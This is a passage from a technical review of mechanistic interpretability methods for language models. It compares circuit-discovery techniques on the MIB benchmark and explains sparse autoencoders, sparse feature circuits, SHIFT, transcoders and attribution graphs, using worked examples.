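Yin and colleagues propose a faster method, CircuitLasso, which uses no patching or gradients. It records the model's activations on many prompts and fits a regression that predicts each component's activations from those of earlier components, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. They tested it on 17 tasks from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers built to contain known circuits. CircuitLasso's circuits differed from the true ones by 3.16 edges on average, compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.61 for EAP. It took 16 seconds per task, compared with 49 for EAP-IG and 34 for EAP. However, regression finds correlations, which may not be causal. Applied to learned features in GPT-2 small, CircuitLasso linked "hunger" to words ending in "-self", probably because the two often occur in the same sentences.

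The table gives the approximate number of passes each method needs for one batch of prompt pairs in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges according to Hanna and colleagues.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of every edge | 32,491 | 0 |
| ACDC | up to 32,491 | 0 |
| Learned mask | 1 per training step | 1 per training step |
| EAP-IG, blending activations layer by layer | 60 | 60 |
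| EAP-IG, blending embeddings | 6 | 5 |
| EAP | 2 | 1 |
| RelP | 2 | 1 |
| CircuitLasso | 1, plus the regression | 0 |

### Results on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) is the main attempt to compare these methods on equal terms. Its circuit track has four kinds of task: IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the easy and harder versions of the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion).

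The scores below are circuit-model distances, MIB's term for the area between the faithfulness curve and 1. Lower is better. The last two rows come from a competition on the benchmark, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. A dash means there is no result, often because the method was too slow or needed too much memory.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | IOI, Llama | Multiple choice, Qwen | ARC (harder), Llama |
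|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.36 | – |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.20 | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, embeddings | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Combined scores | 0.03 | 0.02 | – | 0.04 | – |
| Stable edges only | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | – |

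Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended embeddings is the best method on average, but the margins are often small, and plain EAP does better on the harder science questions. Scoring whole nodes works much worse than scoring edges. On IOI in GPT-2, node-level attribution patching gets 0.38, because selecting a node adds all its outgoing edges to the circuit.

Exact patching does surprisingly badly in Qwen, even though EAP and EAP-IG approximate it. It was so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer prompts, which may explain part of the gap. It also tests each edge with all the others intact, which may not predict the effect of removing thousands of edges at once. The learned mask avoids this problem but still does not come first.

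A low score is weak evidence about small circuits, because circuits with less than 1% of the edges account for only a hundredth of the curve's width. A method would score only about 0.01 worse if these circuits recovered nothing. Yet Hanna and colleagues were looking for circuits with 1 to 2% of the edges, since larger ones are hard for a person to study.

On MIB's other score, the area under the curve, EAP-IG with blended embeddings gets 3.20 on IOI in Gemma. Circuits that always matched the model would get 1, so these circuits give the right name a far larger advantage over the wrong one than the model does.

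Three teams entered the circuit track of the competition. One averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a learned mask that started from EAP-IG's scores. Another noticed that some edges seem to help on some prompts and hurt on others, so it recomputed the scores on repeated random samples of the prompts and dropped the edges whose scores kept changing sign. The third scored whole paths from input to output. Arad and colleagues describe the gains as notable, and some are on the area under the curve, where averaging raised the score for IOI in GPT-2 from 1.85 to 2.43. On circuit-model distance, where lower is better, most gains are a few hundredths at best, and they aren't reliable. The team that dropped unstable edges did worse than EAP on multiple choice in Llama (0.45 against 0.09), although it did well on the same task in Qwen and Gemma. The averaging team submitted nothing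 for models above half a billion parameters.

In 2026, Arora and colleagues, who had independently developed the same method, reported that RelP beats the other attribution methods on MIB. In their own experiments on Llama-3.1 8B, with single neurons as nodes, RelP also did better than integrated gradients in most settings, using one backward pass instead of ten. RelP is therefore the best default at present, though its results are worth checking with EAP-IG or exact patching if a researcher suspects that the behaviour depends on where heads attend.

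### The largest models

The benchmark's largest model has 8 billion parameters. Yin and colleagues say that edge pruning, a learned-mask method by Bhaskar and colleagues, has been applied to CodeLlama-13B. Yin and colleagues' own experiments go up to Gemma-2 9B, but on that model they ranked the features of a single layer and did not trace a circuit. The Chinchilla study reached 70 billion parameters, but it ranked components by their direct effect on the logits and did not search over edges.

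Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, claim to have searched for circuits in Llama-70B. Their method trains a sparse network to supply the nodes, groups the nodes into clusters, and uses another neural network to predict which clusters belong to the circuit. For addition modulo 113, they report a circuit of 347 nodes and 8,923 edges that keeps 82% of the model's accuracy.

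There are good reasons not to rely on this result. The method leaves out attention, as Uddin and colleagues acknowledge, so it cannot show how information moves between tokens. One table gives the running time for the 70-billion-parameter model as 28,400 seconds (just under 8 hours), and another gives it as 28.4 hours. They say that grouping the nodes makes the search efficient, but their table of variants shows the search taking 0.3 times as long without grouping. For GPT-2 small, they compare the method with an "exhaustive" search that took four hours, but even 158 nodes have about 10⁴⁷ possible subsets, too many for any computer to try. They also say that existing methods work only below two billion parameters, although MIB had already run several on an 8-billion-parameter model. They credit edge pruning to the wrong researchers.

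Better-documented searches therefore stop at around 13 billion parameters. Compute is probably not the main obstacle for EAP and RelP, since anyone who can run a backward pass through a model can score all its edges. Checking whether the resulting circuit is correct is harder, because nobody has traced a circuit by hand in a model that size to compare it with.

### What people still decide

A person still has to choose the behaviour and the contrast prompts, and these choices limit an automated search just as they limit patching by hand. Mueller and colleagues note that if the contrast prompt replaces a name in an IOI sentence with a random one, the search looks for whatever makes the model prefer the right name to a random name, rather than how it produces the right name at all. Arora and colleagues avoided contrast prompts by measuring each neuron's contribution relative to zero, and their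 main findings held, but they still had to choose which two verbs to compare in the output.

The result also depends on the threshold τ, which the user has to choose. On IOI, ACDC returned nine heads at τ = 0.0575. At τ = 0.004 it kept 443 edges, including the negative name movers but also several heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported, such as 9.2 and 11.11. These extra heads could be real parts of the circuit or noise, and the search gives no way to tell which. MIB avoids this choice by averaging over many circuit sizes, but someone who wants to study a circuit has to pick one size.

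Even if researchers make all these choices well, they get only a list of components and connections with a score for each. They cannot tell from a high score for head 9.9 that the head copies names. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) states that methods increasingly automate the search, while explaining what they find still largely requires human analysis.

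Coarse nodes make a circuit harder to explain. In the model that completes Python documentation, researchers working by hand had found that one head does different jobs at two token positions. ACDC also found the head, but Conmy and colleagues had left token positions out of the graph to save time, so a single node covered both jobs.

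## Sparse autoencoders and circuits made of their features

Researchers use sparse coding to look for finer nodes than whole heads and MLPs. These nodes are the directions that, according to the superposition hypothesis, stand for concepts. Sparse coding rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary learned from the activations. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network trained on a language model's activations while the model stays unchanged.

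### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes in one activation vector x, such as the residual stream after the fourth layer at one token. An encoder turns x into a much longer list of numbers f, and a decoder uses f to rebuild x as closely as it can:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each entry of f is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. The reconstruction is therefore c plus the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation.

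Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise this quantity, averaged over many tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term, the reconstruction loss, is the squared distance between x and x̂. The second, the sparsity penalty, pushes most activations to zero. Training also keeps every direction at length 1. Otherwise, longer directions and smaller activations could reduce the penalty without making the activations sparser.

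The main variants differ in how the encoder decides which features are active:

- ReLU SAEs use the formulas above. The penalty makes active features slightly too weak: if the right activation is 2 and λ is 0.2, the loss (2 − f)² + 0.2f is lowest at 1.9.
- TopK SAEs keep the K largest values for each token and set the rest to zero.
- JumpReLU SAEs give each feature a threshold, set values below it to zero and leave values above it unchanged.

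Yin and colleagues describe a feature from the last layer of GPT-2 small that is active on "himself", "itself" and "myself". On "He said that himself was hungry", its activation is 1.35 at "himself" and zero at every other token. When they replaced "himself" with "him", the activation fell to zero.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

Suppose a model has only two dimensions to represent cats, cars and music. It uses three directions spaced evenly around a circle: (1, 0) for cats, (−0.5, 0.87) for cars and (−0.5, −0.87) for music. Neither coordinate stands for a single concept. For example, the first is negative for both cars and music.

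An SAE with three features can separate them if its decoder directions are the three above, its encoder multiplies x by the same directions, and b and c are zero.

| Concepts present, each at strength 2 | x | Encoder output before ReLU | f | x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) |
| Cars | (−1, 1.73) | −1, 2, −1 | 0, 2, 0 | (−1, 1.73) |
| Music | (−1, −1.73) | −1, −1, 2 | 0, 0, 2 | (−1, −1.73) |
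| Cats and cars | (1, 1.73) | 1, 1, −2 | 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) |

When one concept is present, the SAE activates the right feature and rebuilds x exactly, because ReLU removes the interference in the other two features. When cats and cars are both present, it activates the right features at half strength and rebuilds only half of x. If all three concepts were present at equal strength, they would cancel out, leaving x at zero. The method therefore depends on concepts rarely occurring together.

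The sparsity penalty is necessary because three directions in two dimensions allow many exact reconstructions. The vector (2, 0) is twice the cats direction, and also three times the cats direction plus one each of cars and music. Both have a reconstruction loss of zero. The penalty is 2λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours the reconstruction that uses only the cats direction.

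### Training on a real model

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small open model whose residual stream has 512 dimensions. Each SAE had 32,768 features, 64 times the number of dimensions, and trained on about two billion tokens of text. Some features stop activating during training and become useless, so every 25,000 steps the researchers reset those that had been inactive for the previous 12,500 steps.

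The SAEs reproduced between 83% and 99% of the variance in the activations, depending on the component. Most of them used between 50 and 215 features per token. The missing part still affects the model's predictions. When the researchers replaced the residual stream after one layer with its reconstruction, the prediction loss rose by 0.24 to 0.58, which was 3 to 8% of the increase from setting the stream to zero.

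They also asked machine learning researchers interested in AI safety to rate how interpretable the features were, from 0 to 100. Random features averaged 53, and random single coordinates of the same activation vectors averaged 33. Features that the circuit-finding method had selected scored 62 for a grammar task and 82 for a task about biographies. The raters tended to notice topics such as politics but miss grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. Even a rating of 82 does not establish that a feature is a natural unit of the model, since one concept can be split over several features and two training runs can produce different dictionaries.

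### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues then combined SAEs with attribution to find circuits whose nodes are features. Their method, sparse feature circuits, works as follows:

1. Obtain an SAE for every attention output, every MLP output and the residual stream after every layer.
2. Write each activation as x = x̂ + ε, where ε is the part the SAE failed to rebuild. The two parts add up to x, so the model's computation is unchanged, but every feature and every error term at each token position is now a node.
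3. Run the model on pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measure its preference between "has" and "have".
4. For each node, use integrated gradients with ten steps to estimate the effect of patching in its value from the other prompt.
5. Average the estimates over all the pairs and keep the nodes whose average is above a threshold in size.
6. Score the edges between these nodes and apply a second threshold.

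An edge's score is the product of three numbers. If an earlier feature changes by 2 between the prompts, a later feature rises by 0.5 for each unit of the earlier one, and the model's preference rises by 0.3 for each unit of the later one, the score is 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3. For an edge between the residual streams of neighbouring layers, the researchers subtract the effect that passes through the attention and MLP nodes in between, because those nodes have their own edges.

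If there is no natural contrast prompt, the method can instead estimate the effect of zero ablation. It then adds up each feature's effects over all token positions, so a feature appears only once in the circuit.

Marks and colleagues include error terms because each SAE loses some information, and with an SAE at every point in the model the losses accumulate until the model no longer works. Keeping the errors as nodes prevents this and shows how much of a behaviour the features fail to explain. But nobody can interpret an error node, and each one can carry as much information as a whole activation vector. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* points out that a worse SAE makes the circuit look better, because it leaves more information in its error node and the circuit then needs fewer nodes to reach a given faithfulness.

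### Subject-verb agreement

Marks and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of sentence in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The two prompts in each pair differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural.

| Structure | Example | Choice of verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | is / are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes / like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does / do |
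| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has / have |

On sentences not used to find the circuits, feature circuits of about 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia's performance, and circuits of about 500 nodes for most of Gemma's. Circuits built from single coordinates of the activation vectors needed about 1,500 nodes in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to explain even half of the performance. Ablating a few nodes of a feature circuit also destroyed the behaviour, while the same damage required ablating hundreds of coordinates in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

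The comparison favours features less than it appears to. The feature circuits include error nodes, and removing the ones in the residual stream severely reduced how faithful the circuits could be. The researchers also left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation, because early nodes respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words. Most of the coordinates they call neurons are not the hidden MLP units that Arora and colleagues later used as nodes, so the results do not show that features are better than those units.

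To explain how the models handle agreement across a relative clause, the researchers chose circuits small enough to label by hand, with 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma. Both circuits contain two pathways. In one, features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote the matching verb forms. In the other, features that detect the boundaries of the clause help carry this information to the clause's last word, where the model has to choose the verb. Gemma also has features that stay active throughout a noun phrase and track its grammatical number. The account is plausible and easy to follow, but each circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.21, which means it covers about a fifth of the behaviour.

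In Pythia, the circuits for relative clauses and prepositional phrases shared over 85% of their features. The model therefore seems to process the two structures in much the same way, which would have been hard to learn from a list of attention heads.

Marks and colleagues also ran the method on behaviours that nobody had chosen in advance. They took tokens that Pythia-70M predicted confidently in ordinary text, clustered them by the model's internal activity, and computed a circuit for each of thousands of clusters. The circuit for one cluster, in which the model predicts "to" before a verb, contained two mechanisms, one for words that can come directly before "to" ("excited to") and one for objects that can ("asked us to"). Most of the other circuits are unlabelled, and the researchers describe evaluating them as an open problem.

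### Editing a classifier with SHIFT

A readable circuit should let people change a model's behaviour in ways they could not without it. Marks and colleagues tested this with Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT), a method for stopping a classifier from relying on information it should ignore.

They trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses using short biographies from a dataset called Bias in Bios. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could do perfectly by looking only at gender. The test data had equal numbers of men and women in each profession. With SHIFT, the researchers:

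1. Found the circuit of features behind the classifier's answers on the biased data.
2. Looked at the text on which each feature was most active and judged whether the feature was relevant to profession.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Retrained the classifier's final layer on the same biased data, with those features still at zero.

They judged 55 of the 67 features in Pythia's circuit to be irrelevant, and 43 of the 46 in Gemma's. The table gives accuracy on the balanced test data. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, which is ideally 50%. The worst group is the combination of gender and profession for which the classifier was least accurate.

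| | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT without retraining | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
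| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as training on balanced data, although the researchers used no balanced data to make the edits. They could not apply the same procedure to single coordinates because the coordinates were not interpretable to them. Even when they used the balanced data to pick which coordinates to remove, profession accuracy reached only 75.5% in Pythia and 65.1% in Gemma.

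But the task may be too easy. The blog post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies, then training a classifier on an early layer of Pythia, matches SHIFT without an SAE. This gives 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% for the worst group. The post also reports that much of SHIFT's effect comes from ten features at the embedding, before any layer has processed the text. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy without retraining, compared with 88.5% for all 55 features. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% overall and 58.5% for the worst group.

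SHIFT did what its designers intended, but in this test it may have had little more effect than deleting words. One clear advantage over deletion is that someone inspecting the features could discover a bias they had not suspected. To show that SHIFT can do more, researchers would need a task where the unwanted signal is not tied to a short list of words.

### Why the cost grows

Sparse feature circuits need three SAEs per layer. For a model with 80 layers, such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama, this means 240 SAEs.

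Each SAE can also be large. An SAE with n features for a d-dimensional activation has about 2dn parameters, half in the encoder and half in the decoder. For GPT-2 small, d is 768, and the public SAEs that Yin and colleagues used have 32,768 features, so each has 50 million parameters. The three SAEs for a single layer would have 151 million in total, more than the 117 million in the whole model. A full set for all 12 layers would have 1.8 billion, about 15 times as many as the model.

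This ratio does not improve as models get larger. If each dictionary has k features per dimension of the stream, three SAEs have about 6kd² parameters, while a layer built like GPT-2's has about 12d². The SAEs are therefore k/2 times as large as the layer they describe. They only need to be trained once, and for some models anyone can download a finished set. Gemma Scope, for example, covers every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

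The search also takes more compute. Two dictionaries of 32,768 features have about a billion possible edges between them. Integrated gradients cannot score a node in the same pass as another node that depends on it, so it must process the model one stage at a time, and the compute it needs grows with the number of layers.

### A few SAEs and a learned mask

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* (2025) uses only four SAEs, placed on the residual stream about ten layers apart. Since later layers read only from the stream, an SAE at one point can in principle capture everything the rest of the model will use.

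The researchers select features with a learned mask instead of a threshold. They train the mask to preserve the model's usual logit difference when every feature outside the circuit is set to its average value for that token position. Because training selects features jointly, the mask is less likely to keep a feature whose effect depends on another that the circuit leaves out. With so few SAEs, the losses accumulate less, and the researchers could drop the error nodes.

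One of the resulting circuits in Gemma-2-9B reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features. On subject-verb agreement, IOI and two tasks about predicting the output of Python code, the mask gave higher faithfulness than integrated gradients for the same number of features. The gap was small for agreement but large for a task that requires recognising that a key is missing from a Python dictionary, where integrated gradients never recovered half the performance.

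A flexible mask might build a circuit that the model does not use, as subnetwork probing did on shuffled weights. To check, the researchers removed their 55-feature agreement circuit from the full model, and the logit difference fell to zero. When they removed random sets of 14 features from both the circuit and the model, the two usually lost similar amounts. These results suggest that the model relies on the selected features, although integrated gradients sometimes scored slightly better than the mask on completeness.

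The dictionary circuit also led to a correct prediction about an error Gemma would make. The circuit relies on features that detect repeated tokens, and these are active whether the repeated name is a key or a value. The researchers therefore wrote a dictionary with ages as keys and names as values, then asked for the entry under "Ethan". This should produce an error message because "Ethan" is not a key, but Gemma gave 66% probability to "1", the first digit of Ethan's age, and 8% to the start of an error message.

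The main drawback of the shortcut is that the circuit shows which information the model needs at four points, but not how the ten or so layers between them compute it. The method finds no edges. Information that the model only carries forward also needs a feature in every SAE along the way, so the IOI circuit contains many features for individual names. Because the mask is specific to each token position, the researchers could use it only on templated prompts. They report no running times, so it is unclear how much compute the method saves in practice.

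### Discrete codes for finding heads

An earlier shortcut for finding attention heads comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (O'Neill and Bui, 2024), which trained one SAE with only 200 features on the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. It used just ten prompts, five of them ordinary examples of a task and five corrupted so that they had no right answer.

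For each head and prompt, they kept only the index of the most active feature, which they called a code. They then scored each head by the share of its codes that appeared only on the ordinary prompts. If a head produces codes 3, 17 and 40 on ordinary prompts and codes 3 and 8 on corrupted ones, two of its four codes appear only on ordinary prompts, so its score is 0.5. Heads with high scores form the circuit.

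The process took less than 15 seconds on GPT-2 small and less than a minute on GPT-2 XL. It matched hand-traced circuits better than ACDC did on IOI and the greater-than task. On a third task, completing Python documentation, it was better than ACDC at finding heads but worse at finding edges. For IOI, it returned 40 heads with a logit difference of 3.62, close to the full model's 3.55. However, O'Neill and Bui picked the threshold that best matched the hand-traced circuit, which is impossible for a behaviour whose circuit isn't already known.

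The search is fast because it never ablates anything, but it therefore provides no causal evidence. It can select a head whose output differs between the two kinds of prompt but has no effect on the answer. It also leaves out the MLPs and depends on well-chosen corrupted prompts. The method uses the SAE only to pick out heads, and O'Neill and Bui acknowledge that the SAE's codes may not be interpretable, so the problem of coarse nodes remains.

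### Sparse regression instead of interventions

CircuitLasso, the regression method from Yin and colleagues, also works on SAE features. If Z₁ and Z₂ hold the features' activations at an earlier and a later layer over many prompts, the method looks for the matrix A that minimises

‖Z₂ − AᵀZ₁‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values in A)

The entries of A that remain above zero in size are the edges.

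Yin and colleagues repeated the Bias in Bios experiment using CircuitLasso instead of the original search. A person still had to pick out the gender-related features, and the times below exclude that work.

| Model | SHIFT, retrained: time | SHIFT, retrained: accuracy | CircuitLasso, retrained: time | CircuitLasso, retrained: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 356 s | 93.1% | 62 s | 94.2% |
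| Gemma-2-2B | 477 s | 94.2% | 73 s | 95.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1,056 s | 96.0% | 125 s | 96.9% |

CircuitLasso was six to eight times faster than SHIFT and slightly more accurate. However, SHIFT edited features throughout the language model, whereas CircuitLasso trained a new classifier on the features of a single layer and removed the unwanted ones from its input. CircuitLasso's approach builds a fair classifier quickly, but it does not trace how the language model processes the text. The test also has the weakness described above, since deleting gendered words does almost as well.

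CircuitLasso's accuracy at recovering the known circuits in InterpBench is hard to judge from the average scores. The true circuits in the 16 synthetic tasks have only 3.3 edges on average, so a method that returned no edges would average 3.3 errors. CircuitLasso averaged about 2.4 errors and EAP-IG 2.2. On average, CircuitLasso found 40% of the true edges in a task, and EAP-IG found 49%.

The biggest drawback of using regression is that the edges it finds may describe the data rather than the model. In their main example, Yin and colleagues traced features in GPT-2 small on 8,551 sentences that linguists had marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. The final step predicted the linguists' labels rather than anything GPT-2 produced. It reached 72.8% accuracy on new sentences, while a version with almost no weight on any feature reached 69.1%. The features at the end of this circuit are therefore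 weak predictors of grammaticality, and their presence in the circuit is not evidence that GPT-2 uses them to choose its next word.

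## Transcoders and attribution graphs

SAEs show which features are active before and after an MLP layer, but those features still connect through the layer's neurons. A transcoder is a sparse network that imitates the MLP layer, so its features can replace the neurons. Researchers at Anthropic have used transcoders to build attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrives at its next token for a single prompt.

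### Why imitate the MLP layer

Suppose p and q are the activations of two SAE features before an MLP layer, and one of the layer's neurons computes ReLU(p − q). When p is 3 and q is 1, raising p by 1 raises the neuron's value by 1. If q is 5 instead, the neuron is off, and raising p by 1 has no effect. So the strength of the connection from the first feature to anything that depends on this neuron varies with the second feature. A real layer has thousands of neurons, and an SAE feature usually combines many of them.

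Patching and gradients measure such a connection on one prompt at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames. Patching might show that this feature activates a later feature on one prompt, but not whether Polish surnames always activate the later feature or whether English surnames do too.

Their transcoder reads the MLP layer's input x and predicts its output y:

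f = ReLU(Ex + b)

ŷ = Df + c

These are the formulas of an SAE, but the target is different. Training minimises

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

where an SAE would have the distance between x and its own reconstruction. Each feature has an encoder direction e, a row of E, which determines what activates it. It also has a decoder direction d, a column of D, which it adds to the residual stream when active.

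The nonlinearity now sits inside each feature. If we leave attention and normalisation aside for the moment, only addition takes place between a feature in one layer and a feature in a later one. The earlier feature therefore contributes

f × (d · e)

to the later feature's input. If d is (0.5, 1) and e is (2, −0.4), their dot product is 0.6, and an activation of 4 contributes 2.4. The 0.6 is a virtual weight, which is the same on every prompt, while the activation varies.

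Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much they could learn from these fixed weights by trying to work out what features in GPT-2 small respond to without reading any text that activates them. For one feature in the ninth layer, the connections from the current token led back to features for semicolons, and those from earlier tokens to surnames, years and an opening parenthesis. The researchers guessed that the feature is active on semicolons inside academic citations, and the text that activated it most confirmed this.

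Transcoder features seem to be at least as good as SAE features. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 SAE features. In GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, replacing one MLP layer with a transcoder damaged the model's predictions no more than replacing it with an equally sparse SAE. But Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate only for the transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

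They also returned to the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small has to predict a later year. When they kept only a few units of the most important MLP layer, transcoder features preserved more of the behaviour than the same number of neurons, for up to 23 features. Adding the 24th, which raised the scores of all years about equally, made performance drop sharply. Even the whole transcoder did not match the original layer.

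### Cross-layer transcoders

Training a separate transcoder for each layer tends to produce many copies of the same feature. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" in an 18-layer research model. With per-layer transcoders, they found a seven-step path in which every feature represented Copenhagen. One likely reason is that the residual stream grows in magnitude from layer to layer in many models, so a model has to keep amplifying earlier information for later layers to use it. Each amplification then appears as a new feature.

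A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) avoids this by letting each feature write to several layers. Its features read the residual stream at one layer, as before, but contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x(i) is the input at layer i and y(i) is the MLP's output there,

f(i) = JumpReLU(E(i) x(i))

ŷ(i) = D(1→i) f(1) + D(2→i) f(2) + … + D(i→i) f(i)

where D(1→i) holds the directions that first-layer features write at layer i. Training adds up ‖y(i) − ŷ(i)‖² over all layers, together with a sparsity penalty of

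λ × tanh(k × size of the feature's decoder × its activation)

for each feature. The tanh function levels off at 1, so once a feature is strongly active, the penalty hardly changes if it becomes stronger still. This reduces the shrinking of active features that the simpler penalty causes.

With a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the seven Copenhagen steps become features in the first layer that write to many later layers. This makes the graph much easier to read, but its structure can differ from the model's. In the per-layer version, Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph omits this interaction, even though the model may work that way.

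CLTs are also larger than per-layer transcoders. In a model with 18 MLP layers, a first-layer CLT feature needs 18 decoder directions, while a per-layer transcoder feature needs one. The average CLT feature has about half as many decoder directions as the model has layers.

### From replacement model to attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues build a graph for one prompt and one next token in six steps:

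1. Swap in the CLT. Its reconstructions replace the outputs of all the MLP layers, which gives a replacement model.
2. Add error nodes. At each layer and token position, an error node supplies the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction, as a constant.
3. Freeze attention and normalisation. Each head keeps the attention weights it had when the original model ran on the prompt, and each normalisation step keeps its divisor.
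4. Compute an edge between every pair of nodes where one can affect the other directly.
5. Use the edges to compute how much each node influences the output through all possible paths.
6. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence.

The first three steps produce the local replacement model. Its output on this prompt is identical to the original model's, but this isn't evidence that the CLT is good, because the error nodes correct for whatever the CLT gets wrong. Even a CLT that output only zeros would give a perfect match, with the whole computation hidden in the error nodes.

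Freezing makes the connections between features linear. A head normally multiplies the information it moves by an attention weight that depends on the residual stream. Once that weight is constant, the head only applies a fixed matrix. RelP uses the same simplification to score edges between whole components.

The graph has four kinds of node: embeddings of the prompt's tokens, active features, error nodes and output logits. The edge from a feature s to a later node t is

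edge(s→t) = a × w

where a is the activation of s, and w is the linear weight from s to t on this prompt. To get w, the researchers take each decoder direction of s at a layer before t, carry it forward through every route of frozen heads and residual connections, and take the dot product with the encoder direction of t. Then they add up the results. A single backward pass from t gives the weights of all the edges into it, so the number of passes grows with the number of active features.

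The edges into a feature, plus any bias term, add up exactly to its input before the JumpReLU threshold. This is an advantage over attribution patching, which only approximates the effect of a change. But the sum is exact only for the local replacement model on the prompt being traced.

A feature may also influence the output through other features. To measure this, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and divide by the total of the edges into the same node, so that each node's inputs add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, A² contains the strength of all two-step paths, A³ that of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on each other node is

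B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends after a limited number of terms because edges only run forwards. Taking absolute values means that a node that suppresses the answer can have as much influence as one that promotes it.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model Anthropic released in 2024. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised that "Austin" tends to follow a sentence like this.

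The attribution graph contained two routes to "Austin". In the main one, Dallas features activate Texas features, while features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features then activate features that promote "Austin". In the other, more direct route, Dallas features promote "Austin" without going through the Texas features.

The table gives invented numbers for a simplified version of this graph, with one node for each group of similar features. An error node has no separate activation, so the table lists only its total contribution.

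| From | To | Activation | Weight | Edge | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas | 4.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.80 |
| Error node | Texas | – | – | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| "capital" | Name a capital | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
| Texas | Say "Austin" | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| Name a capital | Say "Austin" | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.40 |
| Dallas | Say "Austin" | 4.0 | 0.075 | 0.3 | 0.10 |
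| Say "Austin" | Logit of "Austin" | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| Texas | Logit of "Austin" | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Dallas | Logit of "Austin" | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.10 |

The two edges into the "Texas" node add up to 3.0, its activation in the rows below. Texas has a direct share of 0.15 in the logit. It also supplies half the input of the "Austin" node, which has a share of 0.75, so the total influence of Texas is 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.525.

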